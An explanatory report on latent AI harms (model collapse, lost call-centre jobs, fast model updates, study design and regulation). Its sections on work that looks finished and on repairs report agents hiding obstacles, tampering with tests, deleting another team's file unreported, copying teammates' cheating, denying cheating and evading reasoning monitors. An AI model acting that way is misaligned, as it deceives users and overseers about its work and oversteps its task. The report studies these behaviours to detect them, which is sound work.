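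The researchers assume that AI saves effort and that its work is never better than a person's. They also assume that its work gets worse as more people use AI, because of *model collapse*. Developers train new AI systems partly on text from older ones, which can make the new systems' output less accurate and less varied.

In one of their examples, a person's share of the work is worth 4.5 and requires an effort of 2, or 1.5 if AI does it. Two people who do their own work each get 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to switch to AI saves 0.5 and loses almost nothing, since AI is still nearly as good as she is. As others follow, the quality of AI's work falls, but each user bears only half of that fall because her partner bears the other half. Using AI therefore stays worthwhile for her until its work is worth 1 less than her own.

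Let m be the value that AI's work would lose if everyone used it, and d the effort that AI saves, here 0.5. If m is greater than 2d, then

share of people who end up using AI = 2d / m

change in average welfare = −2d² / m

If m is smaller than 2d, everyone uses AI and average welfare changes by d − m.

| Loss of quality if everyone used AI (m) | Share who end up using AI | Change in average welfare |
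|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +0.50 |
| 0.4 | 100% | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | 100% | −0.30 |
| 2 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.13 |

When m is 2, half the people use AI. They do no better than those who work unaided, and anyone whose partner uses AI loses 0.5. The average loss is 0.25, a tenth of what people had before. In the researchers' simulation of this case, welfare rises at first and later falls below its starting point, so early users would be right to say that AI had helped them.

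The result depends mainly on AI getting worse with use. In the top row, where its quality doesn't fall, everyone gains. The result also depends on partners sharing the damage. If each user bore all of it herself, nobody would end up worse off than without AI.

In the game, AI never lowers welfare when people use it for tasks they wouldn't otherwise bother to do, such as transcribing a meeting. But people who get used to AI for transcription may start using it for journalism too. When the game includes habits of this kind, more time spent on routine tasks can increase the total loss, even though AI is useful for those tasks. Someone who assessed each use of AI separately would miss this effect.

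Two of the assumptions look doubtful. AI already does better work than many people, including the undergraduates who had it write their essays. AI has also improved quickly while its use has grown, partly because developers can choose what they train on. The game shows that satisfied users could all be making each other worse off, but it is weak evidence that they are. Baumann and colleagues go much further and conclude that, without intervention, AI "will assuredly and profoundly reduce collective welfare".

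### Call centres and jobs that were never advertised

Employment statistics offer more direct evidence of harm to society. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

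The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or fallen, while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general economic slump is therefore an unlikely cause, but something else that affected only call centres could still explain part of the fall.

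The Philippines, a centre of the industry, shows the opposite trend. Its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even have contributed to this growth. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can hire across borders more easily when AI helps with language. If so, AI could be moving work to the Philippines while reducing the number of jobs worldwide.

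Growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out job losses from AI either, because firms might have hired even more people without it. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a firm could handle the same number of problems with 13% fewer workers. But if lower prices brought in 15% more work, the firm would need as many workers as before.

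Jobs lost in this way are hard to see. The same article cites a Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, mostly because employers hired less. Someone who loses her job knows it, but someone who applies for twenty jobs and gets none can't tell whether there would have been another opening without AI. The customer who got a quick answer from a chatbot certainly can't tell either.

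A fall in call centre jobs is not by itself a net harm. Customers may get help faster and pay less for it, and the workers can do other work that people value. If a company saves $10 million a year by employing fewer people, and the people it would otherwise have employed lose $2 million a year in pay, the savings could compensate them and leave everyone better off, but companies rarely compensate people they never hired.

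How much workers lose depends on where they go next. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed occupation moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures are concerning, but they don't show how much of the loss AI caused, because people also left call centres for worse-paid jobs before chatbots.

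### Work that looks finished

A user can also be satisfied because she doesn't know that the AI has failed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who asks for a summary of ten reports and gets a fluent one may never learn that the AI could open only nine.

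Some agents go further and cheat. The security startup Gray Swan tests how often they do so in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work and crossing a boundary to get the job done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this, so the person who had asked for more space would have got it without being told about the deletion.

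The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, except those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| AI model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
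| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are very large, and a user who checks only whether the job looks finished could miss them. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so the rates don't show how often the agents cheat in ordinary work. When a model recognises a test, it may also behave better than it would at work, which weakens the evidence.

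How people define success also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading AI models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

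Asking an AI whether it cheated may not reveal the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked.

### The version that did the damage may be gone

A cigarette smoker in 1950 could smoke much the same product for decades, but AI changes far faster. Gray Swan lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.

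Frequent model updates make delayed harm much harder to trace. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's model every four months, and one version causes harm that takes two years to appear. By then the company has replaced the model six times, and nobody can run a new trial of the harmful version unless the company kept it.

Shorter use would also make the harm harder to detect. Suppose two years with that version would lower users' well-being by 0.30 standard deviations, and the harm is proportional to the time they spend with it. Four months would then lower their well-being by only 0.05. Researchers would need about 36 times as many people to detect an effect a sixth as large, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

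If everyone switches versions of an AI on the same day, long-term users have all had the same exposure, so researchers can't tell which version caused harm by comparing those users. They would have to compare people who started or stopped using the AI at different times, and those people probably differ in other ways. A trial that finds one version harmless is only weak evidence that the next is harmless too.

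Frequent updates also have a large advantage, since replacing a bad version stops people being exposed to it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted only days, but its effects could last longer, because someone who came to believe in a conspiracy while using it may go on believing in it. Code with a security hole can also keep running after the AI that wrote it is retired. Researchers can more easily find harms common to all versions, such as people talking to each other less, because exposure to them continues through every update.

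### Do more users mean faster repairs?

A developer could reply that wide use is the best safety test, because millions of people try things that no tester thought of, and the company can fix a fault for all of them at once.

There is good evidence that this works for faults in the system itself. Users' complaints helped expose GPT-4o's flattery within days. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it to staff. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's own assessment, those tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when Anthropic monitored the model's internal use. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the number of obstacles its new models fail to mention.

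Users can only report faults they notice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. About 43% concern agents that did more than their users wanted, and 17% concern destructive actions, such as deleting files. Only 1.2% concern tampering with tests. The reports alone don't show whether tampering is rare in ordinary work or users seldom catch it, but the high cheating rates in experiments suggest that users miss a good deal.

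Wide use therefore helps expose hidden faults only if someone checks the work, as Anthropic did. Automatic monitors can do some of this checking, though OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to evade them.

The developer's argument is much weaker for harms spread across society. A company would probably notice if model collapse made its own AI worse, and it would have a strong reason to fix that. But a software update can't fix lower pay for former call centre workers, and satisfied customers won't complain about it.

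The argument fails completely for pressure on other people to adopt AI, because wide use creates that pressure. Improving the product can make the pressure worse, since a parent has more reason to worry about her son falling behind if his classmates have a better AI.

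## How could latent harms of AI be detected early?

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

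A technology gets harder to control partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. This can happen with AI too, even though a company can replace a model overnight. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and tried to retire GPT-4o, so many users objected that it briefly brought the old model back. It retired GPT-4o permanently in February 2026. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found a burst of Reddit posts by grieving users both times.

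Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, which doesn't require predicting the harm. For AI, this could mean storing retired models for later study and releasing each new feature to some people later than others.

### Release first or prove first?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends *iterative deployment*, which means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use each one. If AI improves in small steps, the current system is a good guide to the next one, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI was once more cautious, and initially held back its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now thinks that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", though it might restrict a dangerous model to trusted users. OpenAI also said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would change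 its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. There can be no such evidence of a latent harm until the harm has emerged.

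In iterative deployment, each model may be a small step up from the last, but it can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. That leaves few people who haven't used it to compare with those who have.

In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating companion chatbots more like drugs. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has working safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators would recall chatbots already on sale until their makers met the standard. She argues that a company that acts alone to make its chatbot less addictive will lose users to its rivals. John Torous made a similar proposal for therapy chatbots at an FDA panel, where he suggested assuming the worst case and requiring proof that each chatbot minimises the risks (reported by RAPS).

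Requiring companies to prove a product safe before release works poorly for slow harms. A company could show that its chatbot doesn't displace friendships over five years only by running a five-year trial, and the chatbot would be obsolete before the trial ended. Shorter trials would miss such harms, as drug trials do. Regulators would also have to decide which products to cover. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) reports that people regularly use general chatbots for mental health support, whatever the developer calls them.

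Some proposals for medical AI combine the two approaches. DHInsights describes an FDA discussion paper that compares testing an AI to training a doctor, with an exam first, then supervised practice and regular re-evaluation. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds "silent deployment", in which the AI runs in a real clinic but nobody sees its recommendations. A company could also release an ordinary chatbot in stages, and would learn much more if it chose the first users at random.

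### Matching the method to the harm

| Method | What it can find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release in random order | Changes in mood, learning or work within months | Harms slower than the release |
| A group kept without a feature | Slower harms from that feature | Harms common to all chatbots |
| Long-term cohort | Harms that take years | Small harms that other differences between people could explain |
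| Tests of skill without AI | Skills that people lose or never learn | Skills that nobody tests |
| Follow-up questions weeks after advice | Advice that people regret | False beliefs that they still hold |
| Incident reports | Sudden, recognisable injuries | Slow or diffuse harms |
| Outside access to company data | Hidden failures and unpublished findings | Effects that the company never recorded |

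Medical researchers call staggered release a stepped-wedge design. Suppose a company divides its users into ten random groups and gives one more group a new memory feature each month. After five months, researchers can compare five groups that have the feature with five that don't. Everyone gets the feature eventually, so a staggered release is easier to defend than withholding it permanently. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the feature, so it can't reveal a harm that takes two years to appear. Keeping one group without the feature for longer would help.

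If the company randomises whole towns or schools, researchers can also look for harm to people who don't use the product, such as pressure on parents to buy AI for their children. Randomising individual users would largely hide this effect, because people with and without the feature would live in the same communities.

Cohort studies follow the same people for years, ideally from before they start using AI. They are the most practical way to study AI use as a whole, because someone without ChatGPT can easily switch to Claude. Separating cause from effect is difficult, since AI use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also turn to AI more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) recommends suitable comparisons and repeated observations to tell the two apart.

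Follow-up questions can reach people who would never return to complain. A month after its AI gives advice, a company could ask a random sample of users whether they followed it and how things turned out. If the advice concerned a quarrel, researchers could also ask the other person, with both people's consent.

Even careful questioning of users might miss some harms. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that long emotional interaction with an AI could change what users feel and care about, and that the new feelings would seem entirely their own. Their argument is mostly philosophical, and they give little direct evidence that this happens. Researchers could test it by comparing users' answers with those they gave before using AI, or by asking their friends whether they have noticed a change.

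### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want a study to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. To detect an average difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, they need

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. A difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570 people per group, roughly five times as many as in the trial that took people off AI assistants for two weeks. For an event that happens to a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, the formula is

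people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 takes about 23,500 people per group. Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

Repeated measurement can greatly reduce these numbers for outcomes such as loneliness. If researchers measure everyone once before the trial and k times during it, and any two of a person's measurements have a correlation of r, they need only a fraction (1 + (k − 1)r)/k − r² of the original number of participants. With four measurements during the trial and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 29%. The reduction comes from removing lasting differences between people, so it doesn't apply to one-off events such as a first hospital admission.

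Long latency usually makes harms harder to study. Detecting a harm when only a quarter of it has developed takes 16 times as many people as detecting it once it has fully developed. Waiting helps with rare events that occur at a steady rate, because the cases add up. But a five-year study of any size will miss a harm that never appears before the sixth year. If 20% of participants also drop out each year, only a third remain after five years, so researchers have to recruit three times as many.

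| Study | People per group |
|---|---|
| Difference of 0.10 standard deviations, measured once | 1,570 |
| Same difference, measured once before and four times during the trial | 450 |
| Same difference, randomising towns with 100 participants each | 4,700 |
| Same harm when only a quarter of it has developed | 25,100 |
| Rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| Rise from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 a year, followed for five years | 4,700 |

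The figure for towns assumes that 2% of the variation in the outcome is between towns. People in the same town resemble each other, so each extra participant there adds less information.

OpenAI could easily find enough people, since two groups of 25,100 would be only 0.004% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But it would have to ask them about their lives, because usage records don't show whether someone is lonely.

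### Scanning Reddit for new harms

A trial can detect only the outcomes that researchers think to measure. In October 2026 Rowe and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, proposed looking for unexpected harms in public posts. They used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 about harms from AI and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories drawn from the posts.

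The method is fast. Posts grieving for discontinued AI companions rose within days of the changes that caused them. The researchers found no category for this grief in the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed. Existing collections mostly depend on more formal incident reports. Rowe and colleagues report that the OECD's monitor, which draws on news stories, contains over 17,000 incidents, and that the AI Incident Database contains over 1,600 reports.

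But people can only post about harms they recognise. One user complained that an AI agent had repeatedly called a system "fully set up" when the agent had never built part of it. He found out by testing the system, and users who didn't test theirs wouldn't have known to complain. Over 70% of the posts described harm to the person posting, and harms to society were rare. This method would probably miss a harm like AI making everyone slightly lonelier.

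The posts also cannot show how common a harm is, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The AI model made mistakes too: two researchers checked 50 posts that it had labelled as describing AI harms and found that 15 did not. The researchers sensibly describe the method as a way to find problems for others to investigate.

### What exists in December 2026

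The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to regulators. These incidents include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Separate rules, which take effect later, require the makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor those systems throughout their lifetime.

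Incident reporting could reveal that a chatbot encouraged several suicides. It would miss a slight rise in loneliness or a gradual loss of skill, because neither involves an incident to report. Lifetime monitoring should be better at finding slow problems, but it covers only the high-risk category, which excludes most everyday chatbot use.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. In her survey of these laws, Bernstein reports that California and New York require companies to detect conversations about suicide or self-harm. California also requires them to offer sources of help and remind users to take breaks, and Washington restricts manipulative features that keep people talking. These rules may prevent serious harm, but they address dangers that lawmakers already know about. As she describes them, none requires companies to measure whether users lose friends or social skills.

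Four AI companies also gave METR, an outside evaluator, their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies decided which of that information METR could publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access much like an employee's.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded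 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises OpenAI for running it at all and for its choice of assessors.

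These teams may well find harms that no user could see, such as agents that hide their failures or behave better when they recognise a test. They are much less likely to find harms in users' lives. OpenAI describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, which doesn't include finding out whether people become lonelier or worse at their jobs. To find those harms, economists and epidemiologists would need similar access and the power to survey users and randomise the release of features. Meta gave academics something like this for the trial it took part in before the 2020 election.

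### Privacy, cost and people who go without

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Rowe and colleagues describe someone who had used one as a therapist, deleted the account, and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. If a study linked such conversations to medical records, a single leak could do more damage than the harm the study was looking for. But researchers often don't need the conversations. When a feature is released to randomly chosen users, they need to know only who received it and how those people answered a survey. Studies of suicide or psychosis are harder to run without sensitive records, so they need explicit consent and much stricter protection.

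The cost depends on what evidence regulators demand. If researchers pay each participant $80, a survey of two groups of 1,570 costs about $250,000 in payments, which is trivial for OpenAI but a lot for a start-up. Full approval before release would cost far more. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that such rules would add costs and make helpful chatbots harder to get, though many of these chatbots only teach general coping skills. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring large studies only of products with many users.

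Delay also harms people who would have benefited. At the average value of $124.50 a month from the March 2026 survey, withholding AI from 23,500 people for a year would cost them about $35 million, while withholding it from all American users would cost $172 billion. Using a comparison group is therefore a much cheaper way to learn about harm than delaying AI for everyone, unless the harm is severe enough to justify protecting everyone at once.

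The average loss from going without a product can hide a terrible loss for some people. Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Their reports can't show what would have happened without it, but some of them may be right. Researchers should let anyone in the comparison group who urgently needs the product have it immediately, and end the trial early if either group is clearly doing worse.
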